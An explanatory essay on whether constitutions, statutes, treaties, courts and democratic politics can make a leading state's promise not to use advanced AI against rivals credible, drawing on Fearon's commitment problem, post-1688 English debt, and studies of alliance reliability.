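# Domestic law and democratic institutions as guarantees of a state's promises on advanced AI

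## What does it mean for a state to bind itself at home?

Domestic self-binding means limiting a government's future choices through its own constitution, statutes, courts, legislature or electorate. Governments mostly do it for reasons largely unrelated to foreign policy. For example, a lender may accept a lower interest rate if future governments would need a supermajority vote to repudiate the debt. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) uses this example to explain why a legislature might want to give up some of its freedom. In principle, the same device could reassure other countries.

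Suppose the state that leads in artificial intelligence promises not to use advanced AI to attack, coerce or subjugate other states. A rival that believes the promise can perhaps live with the lead, but one that doubts it may race to catch up, sabotage the leader's programme, or start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be much weaker later. AI makes this old problem more serious because the lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the fear of it could be enough to tempt a rival into extreme preventive action.

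### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a promise would help both sides, but the other side does not believe it because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard account in the study of war. Because war is costly, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it is that nobody can enforce it. For example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convincingly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help, since the one who is shot cannot retaliate later.

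Preventive war has the same root, and Fearon sets it out in a small model. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. State A makes a demand each time, and state B either accepts it or fights; the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A is rising: its chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ ever after. Let δ be the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one, and let C be B's cost of fighting. Once A is strong, it will demand the most that B would accept rather than fight. B can foresee this, and it will attack at once, even if A offers it everything in the first period, whenever

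δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with δ = 0.9 and C = 1. Owning the whole prize for ever is then worth 10. If B waits, it gets at best the whole prize once and a tenth of it in each later period, which is worth 1.9. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of a prize worth 10, less the cost of 1, for an expected value of 4. B therefore attacks, even though an even split for ever would be worth 5 to each side, more than either can expect from the war. The split fails because A has no way to promise it and be held to that promise once A no longer needs to offer it.

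The states in Fearon's example are not lying and understand each other's motives perfectly, but B fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried similarly about Russia's growing army, and Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He does not think this alone caused the war, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one. A LessWrong essay, *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, applies this reasoning to a state that is close to building superintelligence. If the reasoning holds there, a rival could be sure that the leading state's present government means what it promises and still not rely on the promise.

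In Fearon's model, each state is a single actor and there is no enforcer above them. The idea of domestic self-binding starts by dropping the first assumption, because a state contains legislators, judges, officials, soldiers and voters as well as a leader. If a leader who wanted to break the promise had to get past these people, or answer to them afterwards, they might do some of the enforcing. They would do it for their own reasons, and the rival state could neither appoint nor dismiss them.

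### Blocking a breach and punishing it

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be the promiser's best or only option when the time comes. Domestic institutions can make it the only option by blocking a breach, as when a court halts an operation, a legislature refuses the money, or an officer declines to carry out the order. They can also make it the best option by exposing a leader who breaks the promise to electoral defeat, impeachment or prosecution.

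Much of the literature does not distinguish between making a breach impossible and making it more costly. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the subject, traces the idea of tying one's hands in foreign policy to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it for any step that makes breaking a commitment either impossible or too costly. It is clearer to call the first "blocking" and to keep "hand-tying" for steps that make a later breach more costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, uses this narrower sense of hand-tying and contrasts it with sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops. A government bears a sunk cost at the start, whatever it does next, but bears the cost of tied hands only if it breaks its word. When that cost is political, scholars call it an audience cost.

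Blocking and punishing combine in a simple test. Let b be the chance that institutions block an attempted breach, g the gain to the leader if the breach succeeds, and c the expected cost of trying. The attempt brings in g with probability 1 − b, and the leader should expect to pay c either way. A leader who weighs only these things keeps the promise when

(1 − b) × g < c.

With b = 0.5, g = 15 and c = 10, the left side is 7.5, which is less than 10, so the promise holds. Without blocking (b = 0), the leader compares a gain of 15 with a cost of 10 and breaks the promise. With blocking but no punishment (c = 0), the leader has an expected gain of 7.5 at no cost and breaks it again. In this example neither kind of institution is enough alone, but with both the promise holds until g reaches 20. Either raising b to 0.75 or doubling c would raise that limit to 40.

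The numbers have no natural unit and nobody can measure them well, so they are useful mainly for keeping track of what an institution is supposed to change. The gain g is the leader's, which may differ from the country's, and c shrinks if the public approves of the breach. A rival government has to guess all of this from outside, and if it thinks b is near zero, even a limit that would hold does little to reassure it.

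Reiter's book gives some reason to doubt that a government would accept such limits. Reiter argues that states avoid commitments that would force them into war, because they want to stay free to keep out of the wrong one, and that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a member stay out without violating it. That evidence concerns promises to fight, and a promise of restraint cannot draw a state into a war in the same way. Reiter also allows that actors may choose differently when they draft constitutions. Still, a government that fears a breakthrough by its rival will probably want to keep the option of acting first, so it seems sensible to look for escape clauses in anything it signs.

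### Five instruments and who can undo them

A government can put a promise of AI restraint into several legal forms, which differ in how many people must agree before it can take the promise back. The table uses the United States as an example and lists the forms from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The president | The president, at any moment |
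| Executive directive | The president | The same president or any successor, by signing another |
| Statute | Majorities in both houses of Congress plus the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The same bodies, by passing another statute |
| Ratified treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Disputed: presidents have withdrawn from treaties alone, and a later statute can displace a treaty in US courts |
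| Constitutional provision | Normally two-thirds of both houses plus three-quarters of the states | The same bodies, by a further amendment |

A speech does not block any action, so any force it has comes from c, the embarrassment of going back on it. A directive binds the president's subordinates while it stands, which can matter a good deal in a large military, but the president, whom the rival worries about most, can cancel it.

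A statute is the first form that a president cannot lawfully undo alone, but how hard it is to repeal depends on whether the president supports it. A president who wants to keep the limit can veto a repeal, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of both houses under the *Constitution of the United States*. If the president opposes the limit, ordinary majorities in Congress are enough to repeal it, leaving aside the Senate's rules on ending debate. A statute therefore gives a rival state the least assurance in the case it probably fears most, an aggressive president with a friendly legislature. Repeal is also a realistic prospect. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* introduces a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and describes the repeal of landmark laws as something Congress does often.

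Treaties are the hardest of these commitments to rank by how difficult they are to undo. Joining one requires the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, but in American practice leaving has not been as hard. The ranking also differs between countries. In Britain, Parliament can change constitutional rules by ordinary statute, so constitutional commitments are hardly more secure than ordinary laws. Everywhere, the forms that are hardest to undo tend to be the hardest to create, so a government that wants to calm a rival this month has little available beyond speeches and directives.

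### Why a sovereign cannot simply bind its successors

The common-law tradition has long held that a legislature cannot remedy the weakness of statutes by passing one that forbids its own repeal. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." Blackstone cited Cicero, who observed that whoever repeals a law also repeals its clause against repeal. The rule rests on the idea that a sovereign legislature has no superior, which a later parliament would have if an earlier one could bind it. FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself* discusses this reasoning in an argument about Senate procedure.

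American courts hold that one Congress cannot bind a later one, even in modest ways. An 1871 statute provided that a new criminal law would not reduce the penalties for earlier crimes unless it expressly provided for that. In 2010 Congress lowered the penalties for crack cocaine offences without specifying whether the change covered earlier crimes. In *Dorsey v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) nevertheless applied the lower penalties to people who had offended before the change and were sentenced after it. The Court reasoned that a later Congress may repeal the old statute, modify it or exempt a new law from it, by clear implication as well as in express words. A clause in an AI statute that demanded explicit repeal would be weak for the same reason, because a later defence bill could weaken the statute's limit without naming it.

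Posner and Vermeule think that the rule is a mistake. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from the park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. Cicero's trick fails, they argue, if the two-thirds requirement also protects itself. They see real uses for such laws. For example, a Congress that wanted to send a signal to foreign adversaries could pass a large military budget and require a two-thirds vote to cut it. A promise of restraint would work the same way. But they also show how a later majority might evade the bicycle ban without repealing it, by redefining newer two-wheeled vehicles as something other than bicycles, or by ordering the park police to concentrate on litter. A government could evade a limit on military AI in similar ways, such as by relabelling a targeting system as decision support. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts deal with this kind of evasion all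 the time. That is true of tax law, but judges can see much less of secret weapons programmes. The law has not moved their way either, and the Supreme Court restated the old rule in *Dorsey* ten years after their article.

A constitution gets around the rule because, in most countries with a written one, the ordinary legislature cannot amend it alone. Writers therefore often compare constitutions to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. The political theorist Jon Elster did much to popularize the comparison but later came to distrust it. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits this change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that people in politics try to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster finds this too stark but nearer the truth than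 the older view, and notes that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

Seip's remark is less discouraging for a rival state than it sounds, because the rival fears a later, less friendly government and wants that government bound. But the later government never agreed to be bound. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Kis (2009) sets out two relevant objections by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. First, Ulysses was sane before the song and not during it, so it is clear which Ulysses should prevail, whereas a political community that changes its mind may simply disagree with its predecessors in good faith. Second, Ulysses's crew had exact instructions, whereas judges must use their own judgment to apply abstract principles. Kis replies that people who disagree especially need a fixed procedure, because without one they could not decide anything together.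 That is a good defence of constitutions as a way to run a country, but it reassures a foreign government less. It does not answer Waldron's point about judges, so how far the limit reaches will still depend on how particular people interpret it.

The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens with a passage from Spinoza, who held that ministers obey their king completely when they refuse a command that breaks the fundamental laws, as the sailors obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust. An officer who receives an order that an earlier law forbids faces the same problem, because both commands come from the same state. Spinoza's solution works if the officer can tell that the order breaks the law and puts the law first. Both are harder when the leader presents a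 legal opinion approving the order.

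## How could courts, legislatures and openness make a promise to foreigners believable?

The idea that domestic institutions can make a government's promises reliable comes largely from the history of public debt. A king who borrows has a commitment problem. Once he has the money, he may gain by not repaying it, and lenders who foresee this will charge more or refuse to lend. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England largely solved this problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary on new terms. Political scientists later extended the argument from lenders to foreign governments, which have much less power over the state that makes the promise.

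### Royal borrowing after 1688

The Stuart kings treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. When the year ended he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. They did not get their money back until 1628. In theory, a king who hoped to borrow again had a reason to repay. North and Weingast think this reason failed just when lenders most needed it, because a ruler fighting an expensive war for survival cared little about future loans. A government that feared losing a race to build advanced AI might care just as little about its reputation for keeping promises.

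After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or to raise a tax, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the government's lenders owned the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to these terms. Parliament's side had dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove a third was believable. Parliament also agreed to vote enough tax revenue to run the government, so the king had much less reason to cheat lenders.

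Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national product to about 40 per cent. Interest rates fell from 14 per cent on the first long-term loans to 6–8 per cent at the end of the 1690s and 3 per cent in the 1730s. Heavier borrowing would normally push rates up, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government.

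Other historians dispute the timing. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high, and even rose, in the decades after 1688. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still sees 1688 as a turning point but credits different reforms. Even on the favourable reading, the lowest rates came some forty years after the revolution. A rival that must decide within a year or two whether to trust a new AI statute cannot wait that long for evidence.

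Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, build a theory of international competition from the English case. Debtholders lend more, and at lower interest rates, when they can punish a leader who defaults. The government can then borrow in an emergency instead of imposing sudden, damaging taxes, which gives it a considerable advantage over a long rivalry. They apply the argument to Britain's contest with France between 1688 and 1815 and to the Cold War. On their account, limits on a government can make the state stronger, so the state has a selfish reason to accept them.

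### Creditors inside Parliament

A veto player is a person or body that must consent before a policy can change. North and Weingast attribute much of England's success after 1688 to its having more veto players. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees that having more of them helps on average but argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, because much depends on what the veto players want.

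Most members of both houses of Parliament were landowners, who could have gained from a default because they paid the land tax that serviced the debt. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the Commons. Stasavage thinks lenders were protected by their place in the Whig party, a coalition that also stood for religious toleration, a Protestant succession and resistance to France. Whig landowners voted to honour the debt, and even to raise the land tax, to keep the financiers' support on those other matters.

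Events in 1710 give this account a fairly good test, because control of the government changed while the constitution did not. The Tories, who disliked both the debt and the land tax, took over the ministry and won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20 per cent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more to borrow. Rates dropped sharply after the Whigs returned in 1715. Stasavage estimates that between 1690 and 1730, interest rates were about 2 percentage points lower under full Whig control of Parliament than under full Tory control. The number of loans is small, and the return of peace explains part of the later fall, but the rise in borrowing costs in 1710 is harder to attribute to war, since England had been fighting since 1702. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, concludes that British credit became secure only in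 1715, when the Whigs gained unchecked control, a change that should have worried lenders if checks were all that mattered.

The pattern also holds outside England. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, describes how the French crown asked a national assembly in 1576 for taxes to pay bondholders, most of whom lived in Paris. The provincial majority refused and suggested that the king take half of the bonds instead. In Europe's self-governing cities, interest rates were nearly 5 percentage points lower when merchants, who were the main lenders, held most of the council seats. In the nineteenth century, making ministers answerable to parliament was associated with cheaper borrowing only where fewer than half of adult men could vote.

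*Does Democracy Pay?*, by Kalyanpur, surveys the mixed evidence on whether democracies also have an advantage in modern bond markets. Saiegh found that democracies in the developing world rescheduled their debts more often than autocracies did and paid similar interest rates. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh later pointed out that most autocracies never entered the bond market, so comparing existing borrowers leaves out many of the least trusted governments. After correcting for this, they found that democracies had easier access to credit and better ratings. The earlier result still matters for promises between states because poorer countries often borrow from foreign lenders, who, as Kalyanpur notes, aren't voters in the borrowing country.

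### From lenders to foreign governments

Lisa Martin applied the argument to foreign policy in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). Governments negotiate agreements, but they usually need legislators to pass laws or provide money to carry them out. Martin therefore expects other states to trust an agreement more when the legislature has a regular, organised part in it. According to Alm and Burkhart's review of the book, American attempts to use food aid for long-term commitments to countries such as Egypt and India failed without support in Congress. The review also reports that Denmark's parliament gets involved early when its government negotiates in the European Union, and that Denmark has a good record of carrying out what it agrees to.

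These promises require a government to act, though, and a legislature can hold up an aid programme by not funding it. A promise of AI restraint is mostly a promise not to do something. Martin's mechanism should work well for the parts that need action, such as admitting inspectors, but for the rest the legislature has to notice a breach and stop it.

Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) puts more weight on openness and continuity. Outsiders can follow a democracy's debates before it signs an agreement and can expect its next government to inherit that agreement. Together with the work on debt, this gives five ways a domestic limit might persuade a foreign government.

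| Mechanism | What has to be true at home | Why a foreign government might believe the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Veto players | A breach needs the consent of several bodies, and at least one of them wants to keep the promise | It has to trust only the most reluctant of them, even if it distrusts the leader |
| Independent courts | Somebody can bring a case, judges can decide it in time, and the executive obeys them | An illegal order will probably fail, whatever the leader intends |
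| Legislative consent | Legislators knew what they were approving, and the government still needs their votes | The promise has support beyond the leader, who would have to defy those supporters to break it |
| Open debate | Journalists and the opposition can discover preparations for a breach and publish them safely | If nobody has raised an alarm, there is probably nothing to report |
| Stable succession | Losers of elections leave office, and the winners inherit existing laws and treaties | The promise can outlast the leader who made it |

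All five depend on what the foreign government can see. Open debate is especially weak for secret weapons programmes, because the fact that nobody has spoken up is reassuring only if somebody was in a position to do so.

### What foreign states lack

English creditors could vote, sit in Parliament and go to court, and their bank could stop lending to a government that defaulted. A foreign state has no votes or seats in another country's legislature, and it can rarely get that country's courts to enforce a limit on the country's own military. It can still retaliate or withhold trade, but these threats may give it less leverage than the creditors had. The Crown needed new loans in every war, whereas a state with a growing lead in AI may need less and less from its rivals.

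The foreign state therefore has to rely on people inside the leading state, such as voters afraid of war, companies with customers abroad, or an opposition party worried that the government might use the same AI systems against its own citizens. The Whig coalition is an encouraging precedent because it protected lenders, who were a small minority. But those lenders could offer votes in the Commons in exchange. A foreign government has no votes to offer, and a party that openly took its side could lose support at home.

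In the English case, Parliament's reliability towards lenders in London left France facing a better-funded enemy. William III's government spent much of the borrowed money on a war with the French, and North and Weingast consider the growth in debt a necessary condition of England's success in it. An AI statute could similarly leave rivals worse off if it reassured investors and allies enough to speed up the leading state's programme but placed only weak limits on attacking rivals.

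### When a veto protects the promise

Veto players protect an existing law only while at least one of them prefers it to the proposed replacement. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the law limits military AI, and the current statute stands at 6. The president wants 2, the House of Representatives 3 and the Senate 7, and each prefers whatever lies closest to its own position. The Senate blocks any loosening because it would move the law further from 7, so the statute survives. If an election then moves the Senate to 4, all three prefer a law at 4 to the one at 6 and can agree to weaken it at once, even though there are still three veto players.

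The example assumes that the president needs a new law before breaking the promise. If the promise was only a speech, the president can act alone, and Congress has to pass a law over his veto to stop him. The institutions that would have protected a promise made in a statute now make the breach harder to stop, and adding another chamber would make it harder still.

Whether a limit lasts can therefore depend on what happens if nobody can agree on anything, which Stasavage calls the reversion point. With ordinary taxes, deadlock leaves existing rates in place. With debt, deadlock can lead to default, because after a fall in revenue any one veto player can refuse both higher taxes and lower spending. A permanent ban on an AI weapon survives deadlock as long as the executive obeys it. A ban that expires after five years would lapse, as would a promise to host inspectors whose budget needs a vote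 every year.

The Bank of England improved the reversion point for lenders, meaning the outcome if no new decision was made. If the government stopped paying them, the Bank could stop passing money to the government, so a default threatened to paralyse the state. Stasavage argues that creditors then needed allies in control of only one veto point to block any attempt to take away the Bank's powers. A comparable arrangement for AI might forbid the military to run certain systems unless an independent body kept renewing their licences. Inaction would then be safe because the licences would lapse, but a government that controlled every veto point could still abolish the licensing body.

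### The inconstant commons

An older tradition holds that popular government makes promises less reliable. In 411 BC a group of oligarchs, the Four Hundred, seized power in Athens and offered peace to the Spartan king. According to Thucydides, they suggested that he should be readier to deal with them than with "the inconstant commons". Machiavelli, by contrast, thought republics kept their agreements far better than princes, who broke treaties for very small advantages. In *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, Gaubatz (1996) presents the two passages together and asks again whether democratic states can make lasting commitments to others.

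Foreigners may doubt a promise partly because governments change. Suppose each presidential election has a one-in-five chance of producing a president who would break the promise. The chance of getting through five elections, or twenty years, without one is 0.8⁵, or about a third. If the president also needed the consent of two chambers to break it, and each chamber independently had the same one-in-five chance of being hostile, the promise would have a 96 per cent chance of surviving. But the same voters choose all three, and parties tie them together. If all three always changed sides together, the chance would again be about a third. England after 1710 came close to this. The Tories took the ministry and the Commons within months, and when the Lords remained in Whig hands, Queen Anne created twelve new Tory peers.

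Majorities can also be unstable even when nobody changes their mind, as the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. Three equal groups of legislators might have to choose whether to keep a promise of restraint, suspend it or abandon it. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second ranks them suspend, abandon, keep, and the third ranks them abandon, keep, suspend. Two groups out of three then prefer keeping to suspending, two prefer suspending to abandoning, and two prefer abandoning to keeping. Each option loses to another, so the result depends on who decides the order of the votes. A rule that makes the existing promise hard to change can stop this cycle, which helps a foreign state that likes the promise.

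Neither problem proves Thucydides' oligarchs right, since a prince can change his mind without an election and a successor can take power without warning. A rival at least knows when a democracy will next vote and can hear what the candidates say about the promise. But if a candidate is campaigning to abandon it, the rival also knows how long it has left to act.

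## Do democracies keep their international agreements more often?

Elections could make a democracy's promises unreliable if new leaders abandoned their predecessors' commitments. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this on alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. When a leader took office with the backing of different social groups from the previous leader's, non-democracies became more likely to drop alliances before they were due to end, but democracies did not. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found democracies similarly steady in their votes at the UN General Assembly and their use of economic sanctions. New leaders did change trade policy, however, under both kinds of government.

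This is probably the most encouraging result for a state that fears its rival's next election. But a government can also fail a partner without ending the treaty, by not helping to defend the partner when it is attacked, and studies that count such failures have quite different results.

### When allies go to war

Political scientists usually measure the reliability of alliances by finding wars that trigger a treaty and checking what the ally did. According to Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, the first such studies found that states honoured only about a quarter of their alliances. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties more closely. Some promised only consultation or neutrality, and others applied only to a particular enemy or region, so a state that stayed out of a war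 had often broken no promise. They found that when war triggered a treaty's specific promises, states kept them 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

Leeds found in a 2003 article, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to violate an alliance. Major powers were also more likely to do so than minor powers, and states were more likely to do so if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed.

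Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at whether allies intervened when war came, rather than at how long alliances lasted. They argue that a democracy's informal promises are doubtful because governments change regularly and because most voters do not make the effort to follow foreign policy, which gives organised interest groups more influence. A democracy therefore gains more than other states from putting a promise in a treaty. On this view, the long life of democratic alliances may reflect democracies' need for formal commitments rather than their reliability.

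The Iraq War offers some evidence of how well democracies keep informal commitments. No alliance treaty obliged the members of the American-led coalition to take part. Between 2003 and 2008, 18 of the 51 leaders who governed its 29 democracies announced that they would withdraw their troops unilaterally. There is no matching figure for autocracies, so this does not show whether democracies keep such commitments more often, but it suggests that a promise of AI restraint would be safer in a treaty than in a joint statement.

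Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the count to 2003 and found that states honoured only half of their commitments. The rate fell steeply after the Second World War and varied considerably with the kind of promise.

| Commitments that a war put to the test | Share honoured |
|---|---|
| All, before 1945 | 66% |
| All, 1945–2003 | 22% |
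| Neutrality agreements, whole period | 78% |
| Offensive alliances, whole period | 74% |
| Defence pacts, whole period | 41% |
| Non-aggression pacts, whole period | 37% |

Storm gives several reasons to distrust the post-war figure. An ally counts as taking part in a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. The United States therefore counts as violating its commitment in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, although it gave Taiwan's fighter planes new missiles, escorted supply boats and landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. Two more American violations come from a single war in 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. The Arab League's defence pact accounts for seven of the post-war violations.

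The sample is also limited to alliances that faced a test. Only 19 per cent of alliances active after 1945 did, compared with 53 per cent of those active earlier, and NATO is not in the sample. If attackers avoid countries with dependable allies, the most dependable alliances never enter the data.

How reliable the United States looks depends heavily on the measure. On the intervention measure, it honoured none of the five commitments that wars tested between 1945 and 2003. Its record looks excellent when measured by how long its alliances last. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports that America's post-war alliances have lasted more than 40 years on average, against less than 10 for alliances among other states between 1815 and 1944. A rival can't fully judge American reliability from either measure, because a treaty can last for decades without being tested, and an ally can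 help a great deal without joining the war.

Geography may explain part of the democratic record too. Many democracies are in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, where allies seldom have to choose between fighting and breaking their promises. Gibler and Nieman (2019), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, modelled regime type and regional danger together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. Once they accounted for danger, democracies were no more reliable than other states. This analysis may slightly understate the effect of democracy if democracies help make their regions peaceful, but Gibler and Nieman suspect that it is mainly peace that makes democracy easier. In either case, the evidence for democratic reliability is weakest in dangerous environments, and a race to build advanced AI would be one. Nieman and Gibler note in a later essay that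 shared democracy did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938.

### Trade and currency agreements

Economic agreements give researchers more cases, and they can be studied without a war breaking out. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002), in *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, found that since the Second World War democracies have been about twice as likely as autocracies to form a preferential trade agreement. Pairs of democracies were roughly four times as likely to form one as pairs of autocracies.

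Their explanation is that a trade agreement helps alert voters when their leader raises tariffs. Voters notice high prices but can't tell whether the cause is world markets or tariffs their leader raised to please a favoured industry, so they may throw out a leader who has done nothing wrong. Under an agreement, other members will complain publicly if the leader raises tariffs, so voters who hear no complaints have less reason to blame the government. This protection matters more to a leader who has to win elections.

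The figures concern signing agreements rather than keeping them, but the alarm could also discourage a leader from breaking one. A promise of AI restraint might work similarly if inspectors or foreign governments could detect and announce a violation. The mechanism also depends on what voters want. In the model, the leader wants more protection than the typical voter, and Mansfield and colleagues say the model does not cover the reverse case. If the public were more eager than its government to exploit an AI lead, foreign complaints about a breach would do the leader little harm.

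Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied whether governments comply with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as buying imports. Members can choose when to accept this obligation, and those that had accepted it imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not. Governments that had accepted it were more likely to comply when their neighbours did, and Simmons thinks markets did more than the IMF to enforce the rule.

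The work on Article VIII also distinguishes the rule of law from competitive elections, which people often group together as democracy. Governments with a strong rule of law at home were more likely to comply, but competitive elections brought no comparable benefit. One possible reason is that a country known for protecting property has a valuable reputation to lose when it breaks international law. A rival assessing a promise of AI restraint might then learn more from how a government responds to court rulings against it than from how fairly it counts votes. However, investors can punish a breach of Article VIII by moving their money, and it is hard to see who would impose a similar penalty if a government misused military AI.

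### States that sign what they already meant to do

High compliance is weak evidence that a treaty works if the signatories would have behaved the same way without it. This problem is called a selection effect. Suppose 60 out of 100 states have no use for a certain weapon and 40 want it. A treaty bans the weapon, and 50 states from the first group and 5 from the second sign it. Every state then does what it would have done anyway. The treaty still looks very effective, because 50 of the 55 signatories (91 per cent) do without the weapon, compared with 10 of the 45 other states (22 per cent).

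This problem is likely to arise with Article VIII because in 1960 the IMF's board advised members to remove their restrictions, as far as possible, before accepting the obligation. A researcher can account for some differences between signatories and other states, such as income or trade, but not for a finance minister's private intentions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reworked Simmons's analysis with a method that estimates the decisions to sign and to comply together, allowing the same hidden factors to influence both. Once she had accounted for those factors, the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain governments.

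But a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and constrain them when their interests change. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) argue in *Careful Commitments* that the two effects are connected, because a leader who expects voters to punish a broken promise will be more careful about what to promise.

They tested this on alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to promise only consultation in a crisis, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit the circumstances in which members had to fight. Britain and France, for example, agreed in 1912 to consult each other if war threatened. Their military staffs made joint plans, but the text stated that neither government had committed itself to act. The United States limited its obligation to fight under the 1954 Southeast Asian defence treaty to cases of communist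 aggression, so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India.

Democracies may therefore keep more of their promises partly because they make easier ones. Fear of domestic punishment may be why they draft those promises carefully, so the punishment could still matter. Chiba and colleagues conclude that a treaty's effect is hardest to observe in the states it binds most tightly. They also think that other states should be able to learn more about what such a state will do from its promises. If they are right, a broad AI pledge without exceptions would be better evidence of a democracy's intentions than a promise to consult before deploying a dangerous system.

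### Has the advantage faded?

The counts of kept and broken alliances described here all end in 2003 or earlier, and democratic politics has changed considerably since then. Drezner (2022), in *The Death of the Democratic Advantage?*, argues that the rise of populism has eroded democracies' ability to make credible commitments. He treats the future of the advantage as an open research question, so his argument gives a reason to doubt the older results but does not provide a new estimate.

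Polarisation is one plausible cause of decline in democracies' reliability. In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), Rachel Myrick argues that extreme partisanship makes a democracy's foreign policy less stable and its promises to allies less reliable. A change of government matters little to other states when the main parties want similar things abroad, but it matters more as the parties move apart. The finding that new governing coalitions in democracies do not endanger alliances comes from a period when both parties broadly supported alliances, at least in the United States. Recent American reversals, such as leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president, make it harder to assume that this finding still holds.

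Allies have shown doubts about American commitments. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, President Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland nevertheless raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, which Nieman and Gibler read as a sign that the pledge had not reassured it. Poland might have rearmed even if it trusted the pledge, since Russia had become more threatening. Canadian opinion is harder to explain by the threat from Russia. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, while 55 per cent named it as their most important ally.

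Distrust can also change the agreements that allies are willing to make. Leppo's dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, which includes a survey in South Korea, links doubts about a partner's reliability to wanting less military integration with it. The dissertation also describes how states try to manage the risk of abandonment by negotiating more precise terms and stronger joint institutions.

None of this shows that democracies now break more of their treaties. Opinion can shift with one president's speeches and recover under the next. But a rival that no longer expects a promise of restraint to be kept after an election may arm itself, even if the promise would have been kept.

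### From helping allies to sparing rivals

Most of the alliances in these studies are promises to help a friendly state, and states are usually tempted to break them to stay out of a war. A state that promises AI restraint would be promising a rival, and would be tempted by what it could gain from breaking the promise. The datasets contain very few cases of a state that could have dominated others but had promised not to.

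Non-aggression pacts are the closest match to a promise on advanced AI. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's count, states honoured them 37 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any kind of promise. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because states often sign such pacts with countries they already distrust, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in 1939, and because a count that begins with wars can easily miss pacts that kept the peace. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a promise not to attack is easier to keep than a promise to fight.

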